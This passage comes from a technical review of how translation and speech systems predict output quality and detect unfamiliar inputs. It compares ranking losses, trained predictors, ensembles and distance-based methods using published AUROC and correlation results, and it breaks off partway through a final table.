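and the soft rank of a is 3 minus this. If the predictions are at least ε apart, the ranks are exactly 1 and 2. If they are closer, the ranks move towards 1.5 and depend on the distance between them.

In the four-item example with ε = 1, the soft ranks are 1.375, 2.775, 2.475 and 3.375. Using them in place of the predicted ranks in the Spearman formula gives a loss of −0.859. Raising the third prediction from 2.1 to 2.3 now lowers the loss to −0.877, so training can raise this prediction. With ε = 0.1, the soft ranks equal the exact ranks and the gradient vanishes again.

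*SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general trade-off between staying close to the original function and having useful gradients. The software offers several kinds of soft ranking, and can also compute the loss with exact ranks while taking the gradient from the soft ones. *SoDeep* (2019) had earlier trained a separate neural network on synthetic data to output the ranks of a list of numbers, and used that network in the loss.

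Fathullah and colleagues set ε to a surprisingly small 0.000001. With this value, the gradient in the formula above is nonzero only where neighbouring predictions are less than a millionth apart. Training still worked, so probably either the predictions were very close together, at least at the start, or the software rescaled them first.

### Why the speech predictors used Pearson correlation

Whisper transcribed about half of the training recordings perfectly, so a ranking loss has no correct order for them. Suppose a batch of 100 contains 50 perfect transcripts, and the loss assigns them arbitrary ranks from 1 to 50. Even a predictor given every exact WER would have to guess their order, and its Spearman correlation would average only about 0.875. Much of the training signal would push the predictor to reproduce a meaningless order.

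Fathullah and colleagues therefore trained the speech predictors with L = −r, where r is the Pearson correlation between predictions and targets in the batch. Recordings with the same WER have the same target, so the loss does not impose an arbitrary order on them. The Pearson loss also needs no soft ranks because it changes smoothly with every prediction. In the four-item example, the correlation is 0.84, and raising the third prediction from 2.1 to 2.3 increases it to 0.85.

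Pearson correlation is sensitive to outliers, so recordings with extreme WERs strongly influence training. It also fails when almost all targets are equal. Fathullah and colleagues tried to predict the difference in errors between a small and a large Whisper model, but the difference was zero for about 74% of the training recordings, and training was unstable.

### Which design choices mattered

Fathullah and colleagues compared NAP designs by training each variant to predict the mutual information of the three T5 models. They scored each variant by its average AUROC in detecting six sets of OOD text. In their main OOD experiments, repeated runs differed by about two points on a single test set, so differences of that size between variants are weak evidence. The tests don't show which design best predicts BERTScore or WER.

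The choice of loss made little difference. The average AUROC was 70.1% with mean absolute error, 70.2% with root mean squared error, 72.1% with Pearson correlation and 72.3% with Spearman correlation. Fathullah and colleagues call the correlation losses consistently better and suggest that this is because they don't require the predictor to match exact scores. The correlation losses did better on average, but not on every test set. Spearman beat root mean squared error by 4.5 points on one news test set (78.1% to 73.6%), but the two were equal on Reddit comments and within half a point of each other on both medical test sets.

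The head mattered much more. The variants in the table use average pooling and differ in the function after the first linear layer. Fathullah and colleagues adjusted the layer sizes so that two-layer and three-layer heads had the same number of parameters.

| Function after the first linear layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 70.5 | 72.3 |
| Exponential, with layer normalisation | 57.9 | 62.9 |
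| Tanh | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| Tanh, with layer normalisation | 51.8 | 56.6 |
| ReLU (sets negative numbers to zero) | not tested | 46.3 |

Replacing tanh with softmax added 13 points with two layers and 15 with three. Adding the third layer to the softmax head gained less than two points. But on Wikipedia articles about Kyoto, the three-layer tanh head did better than the softmax head, reaching 62.0% compared with 54.7%.

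Fathullah and colleagues attribute the gain to the similarity between softmax outputs and the probabilities that define mutual information. The smoothing constant ε, which they kept the same throughout, could be another reason. A softmax over thousands of units makes each value tiny, so an untrained softmax head gives almost the same score to every input in a batch. With ε at 0.000001, only scores this close together have a gradient. Heads with more widely spread scores may have hardly trained, which would fit the ReLU head's result of 46.3%, worse than guessing. Comparing heads trained with a squared-error loss, which has no smoothing constant, would help separate the two explanations.

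T5 Large has 24 encoder layers, but the head can read the vectors from a layer before the last, so the predictor doesn't need the layers after it. The times in the table are for the 8,079 test sentences.

| Encoder layers used | Parameters, including head | Time | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 356 million | 17.9 s | 72.3 |
| 21 | 310 million | 15.3 s | 70.7 |
| 18 | 280 million | 12.7 s | 71.5 |
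| 15 | 243 million | 9.9 s | 71.8 |
| 12 | 205 million | 7.5 s | 69.9 |

Removing nine layers cut the time by 45% and lowered AUROC by half a point. Fathullah and colleagues place the start of the decline at 12 layers, but AUROC falls by only 2.4 points there, and it is also lower with 21 layers than with 15. Most of the information the predictor uses for OOD detection is therefore present by the middle of the encoder. Features such as topic and style might be enough for that task, so predicting translation errors could still depend more on the later layers.

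### What a ranking loss gives up

A predictor trained on order produces scores without a unit. Adding 100 to every prediction or multiplying every prediction by 10 changes neither the Spearman nor the Pearson loss. The Spearman loss also stays the same under any other transformation that keeps the order, such as taking the exponential. A NAP trained on BERTScore might therefore give one sentence a score of 2.4 and another 2.1, which means only that it predicts a better translation for the first. The scores are not calibrated, meaning they can't be read as estimates of the actual BERTScore.

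Search engines and advertising systems have the same problem, because they rank documents but sometimes also need the probability of a click. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) compared losses on a public set of web searches. A model trained only to rank and a model trained to predict relevance ranked about equally well, scoring 0.458 and 0.463 on a standard ranking measure. But the ranking model's scores were useless as probabilities. Their average log loss, which is lower for better probabilities, was 23.8, compared with 0.60 for the other model.

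One can calibrate the scores after training. Platt scaling fits two numbers, A and B, so that 1 / (1 + exp(−(As + B))) matches how often items with score s are relevant. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and it also works for targets such as WER. Both need held-out examples with known outcomes, and neither can improve a poor ranking.

The other option is to combine a ranking loss with a regression loss. Bai and colleagues found that common versions of the two losses reach their minimum at different scores. For two documents with click probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the regression loss is lowest when the scores are 2.20 apart, and the ranking loss when they are 0.59 apart. They changed the ranking loss so that the same scores minimise both, and YouTube adopted the method for its search. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems*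 (2025) lists five other methods for reconciling ranking with regression. The Spearman loss doesn't have this conflict, since predictions that equal the targets are also in the right order. An imperfect predictor may still have to trade accurate scores against correct order, and Fathullah and colleagues tested the losses only separately.

The missing calibration matters more for an absolute threshold than for a relative one. A company that wants a person to check the tenth of its recordings with the lowest predicted quality can run the predictor on a sample of typical recordings and find the cutoff score without any transcripts. If it wants to reject recordings with an expected WER above 20%, it has to decode a held-out sample, compare the results with reference transcripts, and find the score at which the average WER crosses 20%. It would have to repeat this when the kind of recording changes,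 because the same score may then correspond to a different WER.

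## How well do trained predictors flag out-of-distribution inputs compared with ensembles?

Fathullah and colleagues report that a NAP detects OOD inputs better than the ensemble whose disagreement it learned to predict. They fine-tuned three copies of T5 Large on English-German talks from IWSLT 2017. The in-distribution inputs were 8,079 held-out sentences from the same collection. The OOD inputs came from six sets of English text: two of news (1,997 and 1,418 sentences), two of medical text (500 and 1,000), one of Reddit comments (1,392) and one of Wikipedia articles about Kyoto (1,160).

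The NAP was trained only on talks, so it had no direct training in recognising other kinds of text. It can detect them only if the features that predict disagreement on talks are more common in those texts.

### How closely the predictor copied its targets

The largest NAP's correlation with the ensemble's mutual information was 0.56 on the test talks, compared with 0.55 for a T5 distilled from the ensemble. On a second collection of talks, from 2016, the NAP reached 0.51 and the distilled model 0.48. Repeated runs differed by about 0.01, so the NAP predicted the ensemble's disagreement at least as well as the distilled model, which has to write out a translation first.

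Encoder size hardly mattered for predicting mutual information. A NAP on the encoder of T5 Small, which has about a tenth as many parameters as the large one, still had a correlation of 0.54 with the large models' mutual information on the test talks. Size mattered more for entropy, where the correlation was 0.40 with the small encoder and 0.63 with the large one. Disagreement between the models may therefore depend on fairly simple features of a sentence that even a small encoder picks up.

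With a correlation of only 0.56, the NAP and the ensemble rank many sentences differently, so either one could detect OOD inputs better than the other.

### Detection on six kinds of text

The table shows the AUROC in percent when all three methods use mutual information as the warning score. Repeated runs differed by about two points. The familiar talk sentences average 27.8 tokens.

| OOD inputs | Tokens per sentence | Ensemble | Distilled T5 | NAP |
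|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2019 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 70.5 |
| News, 2020 | 49.1 | 63.4 | 61.2 | 78.1 |
| Medical, development set | 33.7 | 67.2 | 63.4 | 77.9 |
| Medical, test set | 34.7 | 67.6 | 63.4 | 81.2 |
| Reddit comments | 26.8 | 64.4 | 61.9 | 71.4 |
| Kyoto articles | 40.2 | 47.0 | 40.8 | 54.7 |
| Average | | 61.4 | 57.7 | 72.3 |

The NAP beat the ensemble on every set, by 7 to 15 points. News and medical text count twice in the average, but the lead is almost the same when the four kinds of text have equal weight (70.0% to 59.9%). The NAP is also about 138 times faster than the ensemble if the ensemble's three models run one after another.

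The NAP's lead over the ensemble depends on which score it is trained to predict. A NAP trained on entropy averaged 53.2%, about the same as the ensemble's entropy (52.6%). A NAP trained on confidence averaged 51.0%, which beats the ensemble's 42.4% but is close to guessing. On Reddit comments, entropy was the ensemble's best score, and its 72.2% matched the NAP's best result. Someone who knew to expect informal text could therefore have used the ensemble's entropy without losing accuracy, but it scored 33.8% on the Kyoto articles.

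### Scores below 50%

The NAP trained on confidence had an AUROC of 27.3% on the Kyoto articles, so in almost three quarters of the pairs of one article sentence and one talk sentence, it gave the talk sentence the higher warning score. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 72.7% but lower it on Reddit comments from 70.4% to 29.6%, so choosing the right direction requires knowing what kind of text will arrive.

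One cause is length, since translation models tend to be more confident about long outputs and the Kyoto sentences are almost 50% longer than the talk sentences. Another possible cause is that articles about Kyoto contain many Japanese names that stay unchanged in German, and a model can copy a name with high confidence even if its training data didn't cover the subject.

Length doesn't explain every case. Fathullah, Xia and Gales also trained five models to translate English into Russian, using 58 million sentence pairs, and tested whether their uncertainty separated medical text from news. The medical sentences were slightly shorter than the news sentences (30.3 tokens to 30.9), yet the AUROC for entropy was 39.3%. The models were more confident about the medical text, perhaps because its sentences are more literal and leave less choice of wording. On the Kyoto articles, the AUROC for entropy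 was 51.0% with these models but 30.1% with five smaller English–German models, so how well entropy detects a kind of text depends on the model as well as the text.

Mutual information is less affected by this problem because it leaves out data uncertainty, which can be low for an easy sentence from any source. In the English–Russian experiment, using mutual information instead of entropy raised the result on medical text from 39.3% to 53.2%, which is still too low to be useful.

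### Why the ensemble did worse

Oddly, the NAP, a small network, detects out-of-distribution inputs better than the ensemble that supplied its training targets. Fathullah and colleagues suggest that this is due to exposure bias, since the ensemble scores its own translations while the NAP learned from scores computed on human translations.

Malinin and Gales provide some support for this with the German sentences that their English–German ensemble copied. Mutual information detected these sentences with an AUROC of 74.4% when computed along the ensemble's best output and 99.4% when the decoder received a correct English translation instead, so the text in the decoder can make a large difference. But the models had learned to write German, so an English output would have raised their uncertainty simply because it was unfamiliar. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about English news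 or medical text with a normal German translation.

Exposure bias doesn't explain two results well. First, if it were the main problem, the NAP trained on entropy should also have clearly beaten the ensemble's entropy, and it didn't. Second, the Laplace student of Fathullah, Xia and Gales beat an ensemble even though it decodes its own output and is as exposed to its own mistakes as the ensemble is. In the English–Russian experiment, it reached 63.4% on medical text, compared with 53.2% for a deep ensemble of five, and 70.2% on the Kyoto articles, compared with 60.3%. Those leads are about as large as the NAP's.

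That student would also have been a stronger baseline for the NAP than the distilled T5 in the table, which used the older method of predicting a distribution over sets of token probabilities. On medical text with the English–German models, the older method had an AUROC of only 57.1%, compared with 73.1% for the Laplace student. The NAP led the distilled T5 by almost 15 points, but its lead over a Laplace student would probably have been much smaller.

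The exposure bias explanation would be easy to test on the news and medical sets, because they come with German references. One could feed these references to the ensemble, compute mutual information along them and measure the AUROC again. If it rose from around 64% to the NAP's 77%, exposure bias would account for the gap on those sets. Fathullah and colleagues don't report this experiment.

Noise in the NAP's training targets is another possible explanation. How much three models disagree about one sentence is a rough estimate of how uncertain a larger group of models would be. The NAP learned from more than 200,000 such estimates, and it can only reproduce the part that varies regularly with the encodings. Errors specific to individual sentences would largely average out, while the effects of broader features such as topic and style would remain. This would explain how the NAP can detect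 unfamiliar text better than its own targets do while agreeing with them only moderately, but nobody has tested this explanation for NAPs.

### Removing data uncertainty from the score

Mutual information and data uncertainty tend to rise together, so a NAP trained to predict the first also learns something about the second. Fathullah and colleagues tried to separate them with a loss that rewards correlation with mutual information and penalises correlation with data uncertainty:

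loss = −ρ(s, k) + α |ρ(s, d)|

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation within a batch, s stands for the NAP's scores, k for the ensemble's mutual information and d for its data uncertainty. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty. (The published formula has a minus sign before α. With the Spearman loss as they define it, minimising that version would reward correlation with data uncertainty, the opposite of their stated aim, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

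For example, one NAP might have a correlation of 0.56 with mutual information and 0.40 with data uncertainty, while another has 0.48 and 0.05. With α = 0, the first has the lower loss, −0.56 compared with −0.48. With α = 1, the losses are −0.16 and −0.43, so the second has the lower loss even though its correlation with mutual information is weaker.

| OOD inputs | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
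|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2019 | 70.5 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| News, 2020 | 78.1 | 85.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 |
| Medical, development set | 77.9 | 86.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 |
| Medical, test set | 81.2 | 86.8 | 87.7 | 83.3 |
| Reddit comments | 71.4 | 61.7 | 57.3 | 51.1 |
| Kyoto articles | 54.7 | 70.2 | 76.5 | 77.9 |
| Mean of all six sets | 72.3 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 75.9 |

With α = 1, the average AUROC rises by 6 points and the AUROC on the Kyoto articles by 22, but the AUROC on Reddit comments falls by 14. Entropy, which consists largely of data uncertainty, detected Reddit comments well (72%), was close to chance on news and medical text, and was far below chance on the Kyoto articles (about 34%). This suggests that removing data uncertainty from the score removes a useful signal for Reddit comments and a misleading one for the Kyoto articles. Reddit comments are full of slang, typing errors and unfinished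 sentences, which are hard for any model to translate, so it makes sense that data uncertainty would help detect them.

Fathullah and colleagues compared the four values of α on the same six sets they used to report results, and they mention no separate OOD data for choosing α. The 78.6% figure is therefore the best of four results on the test data. Choosing α this way probably inflates the figure only slightly, because all three positive values beat α = 0 on average, and the difference between 0.5 and 1 is smaller than the variation between runs.

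The best α depends on the type of text, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the method. Tuning on news would give an α of 1, while tuning on Reddit comments would give 0. If most of the unusual inputs in a real system are informal messages, the α with the best published average would make detection worse.

The comparisons of losses and heads in the previous section also used these six sets. This probably had little effect on the main result either, because a two-layer softmax head and a squared-error type of loss both averaged above 70%. But a developer without OOD data could easily have chosen the three-layer tanh head, which averaged 56.9% and would have done worse than the ensemble.

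### Length and other missing controls

Five of the six OOD sets have longer sentences on average than the talks, and the sixth, Reddit comments, has shorter ones. A detector that only counted tokens would therefore probably do better than guessing on those five sets. How much better depends on how widely the lengths vary, which the averages don't show. If lengths in every set were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 tokens, counting tokens would give an AUROC of about 77% on the 2020 news, almost the same as the NAP. It would give 67% on the Kyoto articles and about 60% on the 2019 news and the medical text. Real sentence lengths are skewed, so these figures are rough.

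Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the NAP does best on medical text, whose sentences are only about a quarter longer than those of the talks. But it could explain part of the results. It could also explain why, under the decorrelation loss, detection improved on all five sets with longer sentences and fell on the one with shorter sentences, as one would expect if the new loss had made the score depend more on length. The data uncertainty explanation fits the same results, and only a length baseline could separate the two.

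Fathullah and colleagues had suitable data to control for sentence length. The 2016 talks are familiar in topic and style, but their sentences average 46.4 tokens. If the NAP scored these talks about the same as the shorter ones, length would be unlikely to explain its detection of the 2020 news. If it flagged them as often as the news, much of that apparent detection would be detection of long sentences. The published results include the NAP's correlations on the 2016 talks but no AUROC.

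Other studies give reason to check the effect of length. Malinin and Gales compared mutual information with and without dividing it by the output's length. Division raised the AUROC on audiobook transcripts from 60.4% to 73.2%, but lowered it on French input from 78.4% to 65.2%. Both changes are larger than the NAP's average lead over the ensemble. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) reports that uncertainty scores for translations by Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, also depend strongly on length, while quality metrics such as COMET hardly do. In their study of OOD translation, Xiao and colleagues tested a length baseline by withholding translations in order of length and measuring the average quality of the rest. This worked worse than withholding translations at random. Because their test measured quality, it doesn't show how well length separates talks from news.

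The ensemble had only three members, which probably disagree less than separately trained models would because they all started from the same pretrained T5. More members might help, but there is some evidence that they wouldn't close the gap. Fathullah, Xia and Gales's five English–German models, which started from different random weights, scored slightly lower than the three T5 models on medical text, Reddit comments and Kyoto articles. Their familiar text was news, though, so the scores are only loosely comparable. The ensemble could also have used reverse mutual information, which Malinin and Gales found much better than mutual information for input in the wrong language. But it was less than two points better on English audiobook transcripts, so it probably wouldn't have changed the result.

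A more serious limitation is that every result uses talks as the familiar domain. The NAP gives higher scores to news than to talks, which could be because news is unfamiliar or because the NAP gives high scores to dense written prose even when that prose is familiar. Training a NAP on news and testing it on talks would distinguish the two explanations. If news still got the higher scores, they would reflect a property of news rather than unfamiliarity.

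The OOD results also cover only translation. Fathullah and colleagues used no OOD recordings in their Whisper experiments, so it is unknown whether a NAP can detect unfamiliar speech. The speech ensemble of Malinin and Gales already detected meetings and French recordings with AUROCs of 95% or more, so a NAP would have less room to improve detection, and its advantage would mainly be speed.

### What an AUROC of 78% means in use

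An AUROC of 78% sounds high, but it compares one OOD input with one familiar input, and a real system has to set a threshold for a stream in which most inputs are familiar. To see what this involves, assume that the scores of familiar and OOD inputs have normal distributions with the same variance. If the two averages are d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For an AUROC of 78%, d is 1.09.

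A developer who accepts false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average score for familiar inputs. That threshold is 0.55 standard deviations above the OOD average, so only 29% of OOD inputs exceed it. If 200 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the detector catches 58 of them but also flags 490 of the 9,800 familiar inputs, so only 11% of its 548 alarms are correct.

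| AUROC | Where it occurs | OOD inputs caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61.4 | Ensemble, average | 11% | 4% |
| 72.3 | NAP, average | 21% | 8% |
| 78 | NAP with decorrelation, average | 29% | 11% |
| 88 | NAP with decorrelation, best set | 51% | 17% |

By this calculation, the NAP catches about twice as many OOD inputs as the ensemble for the same number of false alarms, but it still misses most of them. At an AUROC of 78%, lowering the threshold enough to catch 90% of the OOD inputs would also flag about 58% of the familiar ones. The real figures could be better or worse, because two detectors with the same AUROC can differ a lot at low false-alarm rates, and Fathullah and colleagues report only the AUROC.

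The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common OOD inputs are. With the same detector and threshold, about 59% of alarms would be correct if OOD inputs made up 20% of the stream instead of 2%. Setting the threshold requires only a sample of in-distribution inputs, but estimating the share of correct alarms requires knowing how often OOD inputs arrive.

The detector is more useful when inputs arrive in groups from one source, such as the sentences of a document. If the scores of ten sentences were independent, averaging them would increase the separation from 1.09 to 3.45 standard deviations, and the detector would catch about 96% of the OOD groups at the same 5% false-alarm rate. Sentences from one document share a topic and style, so the real gain would be smaller. Where the AUROC is below 50%, as it is for the Kyoto articles with the ensemble's mutual information, averaging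 would make a document even more likely than a single sentence to look familiar.

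## Does distance from the training data reveal unusual inputs, and are those the inputs that fail?

A NAP detects unfamiliar text as a side effect of learning to predict another score. A more direct method is to measure how far an input's encodings are from those of the training data. This requires training inputs but no references, quality scores or ensemble. If the method uses only the encoder's vectors, it also needs no decoding.

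### How to measure the distance

Distance methods usually start by averaging the encoder's final-layer vectors into one vector z per input. To use Mahalanobis distance, one computes the mean μ of these vectors over the training data and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much they vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. The distance of a new input is

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

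This is the squared distance, but squaring doesn't change the ranking of the inputs. Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little.

Suppose the encodings have two dimensions, and the training data are centred on (0, 0) with a variance of 9 horizontally, 1 vertically and no correlation. Input A lies at (9, 0) and input B at (0, 3). The squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre is 81/9 = 9 for A and 9/1 = 9 for B. A is three times as far from the centre in a straight line, but both are three standard deviations away.

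Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, adapted a relative version for translation and summarisation. It subtracts the distance to a broad background corpus, such as text from the web:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

MD₀ uses the mean and covariance of the background encodings. If the background in the example is centred on (0, 2) with variances of 9 and 4, A's distance to it is 81/9 + 4/4 = 10 and B's is 1/4. The relative distances are −1 for A and 8.75 for B. Only B gets a high warning score, because it is ordinary web text that differs from the training data, whereas A is unusual compared with both the training data and the background.

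Subtracting the background also removes noise, which matters because real encodings have hundreds of dimensions (512 in Ren and colleagues' translation model). If familiar encodings follow a normal distribution in 512 dimensions, their Mahalanobis distances average 512 with a standard deviation of 32. If the OOD inputs differ only by a shift of three standard deviations in one direction, their average distance is 9 higher. This would give an AUROC of 95% with two dimensions, but it gives only 58% with 512 because random variation in the other 511 directions hides the shift. The subtraction cancels this variation where the background varies in the same way as the training data.

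Robust density estimation (RDE) reduces the number of dimensions instead. It applies principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation, and then estimates the covariance from the most tightly clustered part of the training data, so that a few odd examples can't inflate it. But the reduction can discard the direction in which an input is unusual. In the two-dimensional example, keeping only the horizontal direction would leave A's distance at 9 but reduce B's to 0.

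### Distance and perplexity in translation

Ren and colleagues trained an English–French model on data from the 2015 WMT conference. They computed the training mean and covariance from 100,000 sentences of this data, and the background from 100,000 sentences of ParaCrawl, a collection of web text. The table shows how well three scores separate nine other test sets from held-out sentences from the training source (AUROC in percent). The last column gives the translations' average score on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares output with a reference on a scale from about 0 to 1. The held-out sentences averaged 0.674.

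| Test set | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance | Perplexity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2014 | 53.4 | 79.8 | 57.0 | 0.731 |
| News discussions, development set | 67.1 | 86.6 | 49.6 | 0.664 |
| News discussions, test set | 67.0 | 86.3 | 49.4 | 0.671 |
| Law | 51.1 | 38.9 | 39.2 | 0.781 |
| Medical | 70.4 | 84.0 | 36.3 | 0.643 |
| Koran | 73.7 | 95.7 | 65.7 | 0.491 |
| Information technology | 82.8 | 95.9 | 34.3 | 0.588 |
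| Subtitles | 90.0 | 96.9 | 35.9 | 0.552 |
| Reddit comments | 66.8 | 94.3 | 63.3 | 0.565 |

Relative distance reaches about 80% or more on every set except law, while perplexity never exceeds 66% and falls below 50% on six sets. Subtracting the background helps on every set except law, and adds 27 points on Reddit comments. The choice of background matters little, since sentences from another web collection gave similar results. In Hofmann and colleagues' later English–French experiment, the simplest distance measure did only about as well as perplexity. But plain Mahalanobis distance was also much weaker than the relative version in Ren and colleagues' results.

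Ren and colleagues also measured distances between decoder vectors, which requires producing the output first. Decoder vectors gave no overall improvement in translation, but they helped a lot in summarisation when the OOD inputs resembled the training data. For a model trained on BBC articles, relative distance detected articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with an AUROC of 82.8% using encoder vectors and 95.8% using decoder vectors. They suggest that this is because bad summaries look very different from the reference summaries. For example, the model's whole summary of some CNN articles was "All images are copyrighted".

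### Distance compared with ensembles

In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) compared distances with ensembles of five models. For translation they used mBART, a multilingual model with 611 million parameters, trained further on English–German or English–Russian news. They computed 14 ensemble scores, and the table shows the AUROC of the best one for each test. This favours the ensembles, because nobody could know in advance which score to choose.

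| Translation model | OOD inputs | One model's confidence | Best ensemble score | Mahalanobis distance | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Shuffled tokens | 58 | 77 | 100 | 83 |
| English–German | French | 37 | 86 | 92 | 61 |
| English–German | Audiobook transcripts | 80 | 97 | 100 | 83 |
| English–German | Reddit comments | 67 | 66 | 75 | 70 |
| English–Russian | Shuffled tokens | 88 | 88 | 95 | 97 |
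| English–Russian | French | 87 | 88 | 74 | 63 |
| English–Russian | Audiobook transcripts | 97 | 97 | 86 | 100 |
| English–Russian | Reddit comments | 79 | 81 | 72 | 73 |

Mahalanobis distance beats every ensemble score in all four English–German tests. With French input, seven of the 14 ensemble scores fall below 50%, and the lowest is 17%. The model often copied French sentences with high confidence, as did the ensemble of Malinin and Gales.

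The exception is English–Russian translation, where a single model's confidence detects French sentences and Reddit comments better than either distance does. Russian uses a different alphabet, so a copied French sentence would rarely look like plausible Russian output. This may be why the model was less confident about French, but Vazhentsev and colleagues don't test that explanation.

The near-perfect results on audiobook transcripts are weak evidence that distance from the training data reveals a change of subject or style. The examples that Vazhentsev and colleagues print from this set are entirely in capital letters, as in "NO ITS NOT TOO SOON", so a rule that counted capitals would probably detect them just as well.

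In summarisation, the encoder's Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 87% to 100% in all 16 combinations of training and test data. The ensembles' results varied much more. When a model trained on film reviews was given BBC articles, the ensemble scores ranged from 10% to 64%, while the distance reached 100%. For question answering, Vazhentsev and colleagues asked a small T5 questions in Russian, which it answered with meaningless fragments. The distance again reached 100%. Several ensemble scores had an AUROC of only 2%, which means they separated the two languages almost perfectly but rated the Russian questions as less unusual.

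Computing the distance takes little time. In the English–German test with shuffled text, the ensemble took 9,533 seconds and a single model's confidence took 834. The method with encoder distance took 152 seconds, including 2 for the distance itself, and RDE took 165. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe this as 18–20% overhead on top of a single model, but in their timings the two methods' total times are 18–20% of the single model's. In question answering, distance took 731 seconds and the ensemble 7,925.

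Distance methods aren't trained on quality, but they still involve choices that are hard to make without OOD examples. Vazhentsev and colleagues tried several ways of combining the English–Russian encoder's token vectors into one. Averaging the last layer's vectors gave an AUROC of 86% on audiobook transcripts. Taking their maximum over tokens instead gave 63%, and taking the maximum after averaging all layers gave 13%.

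### Unusual text is not always translated badly

Vazhentsev and colleagues justify out-of-distribution detection by showing that quality falls on unusual inputs. Their English–German model's BLEU dropped from 30.9 on news to 11.0 on Reddit comments and 8.6 on shuffled text. But their English–Russian model's BLEU dropped only from 31.0 to 24.4 on Reddit comments, so the same kind of text can hurt one model much more than another.

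Ren and colleagues' evaluation counts the law set as OOD because it comes from a different collection than the training data, but the model translated it better than any other set, including the held-out sentences. Relative distance gave the law set lower warning scores than the held-out sentences. That correctly predicted the better translations, but it counts as a detection failure, at 38.9%. The law set was less unfamiliar than its OOD label implies, since it shares 48.8% of its distinct words with the training data, compared with 45.4% for the held-out set.

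Relative distance can also flag inputs that the model translates well. It separated the 2014 news set from the held-out sentences with an AUROC of 79.8%, yet the news translations were better, at 0.731 compared with 0.674. A filter based on distance would discard many of the news sentences for no benefit.

Across whole test sets, however, distance and quality are closely related. Among the nine sets in the first table, those that are easier to detect by relative distance, as measured by AUROC, tend to have worse translations, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87. For perplexity, the correlation is only 0.10. Nine sets are few, and average quality is not strictly comparable between texts, but the difference between the two correlations is large.

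For individual sentences, perplexity does better. The next table shows Kendall correlations with BLEURT, signed so that a positive value means the score predicts quality in the right direction. "Within sets" is the average of the correlations in the ten sets, including the held-out one, and "overall" is the correlation across all the sentences.

| Score | Held-out sentences | Within sets | Overall | Needs the output? |
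|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.081 | −0.09 | 0.007 | no |
| Relative distance | 0.147 | 0.07 | 0.195 | no |
| Perplexity | 0.309 | 0.30 | 0.286 | yes |
| Perplexity and relative distance | 0.321 | 0.30 | 0.361 | yes |
| COMET without a reference | 0.184 | 0.32 | 0.336 | yes |

A Kendall correlation of 0.195 means that relative distance orders about 60% of sentence pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Perplexity orders about 64% correctly, and the combination about 68%. Within a single set, relative distance barely predicts which sentences the model will translate badly, and on the Koran and information technology sets its correlation is slightly negative.

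Plain Mahalanobis distance is even worse, because within most sets the sentences farther from the centre got slightly better translations. Sentence length could be one reason. The average of a few token vectors varies more than the average of many, so short sentences tend to lie farther from the centre, and they may also be easier to translate. Subtracting the distance to the background's centre would remove much of this effect, because short sentences are far from that centre too.

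Ren and colleagues combine the scores by converting each one to a percentile and adding the two, which requires no quality labels. A sentence at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets 110, which is worse than the 90 for a sentence at the 50th and 40th. The combination has the same average correlation within sets as perplexity alone, so its advantage comes from comparing sentences from different sources. On the Koran set, it lowers the correlation from 0.222 to 0.161. Distance therefore helps when a system receives text from many sources, but it doesn't help find the bad translations within one source.

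Better OOD detection can even make quality predictions worse. For summarisation, Ren and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate the encodings of BBC articles from those of web text. It detected CNN and Daily Mail articles almost perfectly (99.7%, compared with 82.8% for relative distance). But its scores had a Kendall correlation of only 0.233 with people's ratings of summaries from four sources, compared with 0.336 for relative distance. The classifier gave similarly high warning scores to news from other publishers and to casual conversations. People rated the CNN and Daily Mail summaries nearly as good as the BBC ones (0.62 compared with 0.70, out of 1), and summaries of chat conversations much worse (0.38). Relative distance scored the other news between the BBC articles and the conversations, which fits these ratings better.

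### Withholding the outputs most likely to be poor

Selective generation means returning an output only when its predicted quality is high enough and otherwise abstaining, for example by hiding the translation. One can evaluate a score by removing the fraction α of inputs with the worst scores and averaging the output quality of the rest. Plotting this average against α gives a curve that rises faster when the score predicts quality better.

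In Ren and colleagues' translation test, perplexity gave better results than relative distance when the system withheld less than about 65% of the sentences, and worse results when it withheld more. Few translation services could withhold that much, so perplexity would usually be the better single score if the output is available. Combining the two scores gave better results than either alone at almost every withholding rate, and slightly better results than COMET. As the rate rose, the combined score removed the Koran, Reddit and subtitle sentences first and the law and held-out sentences last.

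Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *Rainproof*, used a similar test to check whether OOD filters improve a translation system. They gave existing translation models unusual inputs, either text from other domains, such as medicine and parliamentary debates, or text in a related but wrong language, such as Catalan for a Spanish model. They set each filter's threshold to remove about 20% of the familiar inputs, then measured the BLEU of the remaining translations.

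The table compares three filters. Likelihood is the model's confidence in its output. Information projection, one of Darrin and colleagues' own methods, averages the decoder's token probabilities over the whole output. It then measures the distance from this average to the closest average among a reference set of familiar inputs.

| Unusual input | Filter | Share of unusual inputs removed | BLEU of remaining unusual inputs | BLEU of everything that remains |
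|---|---|---|---|---|
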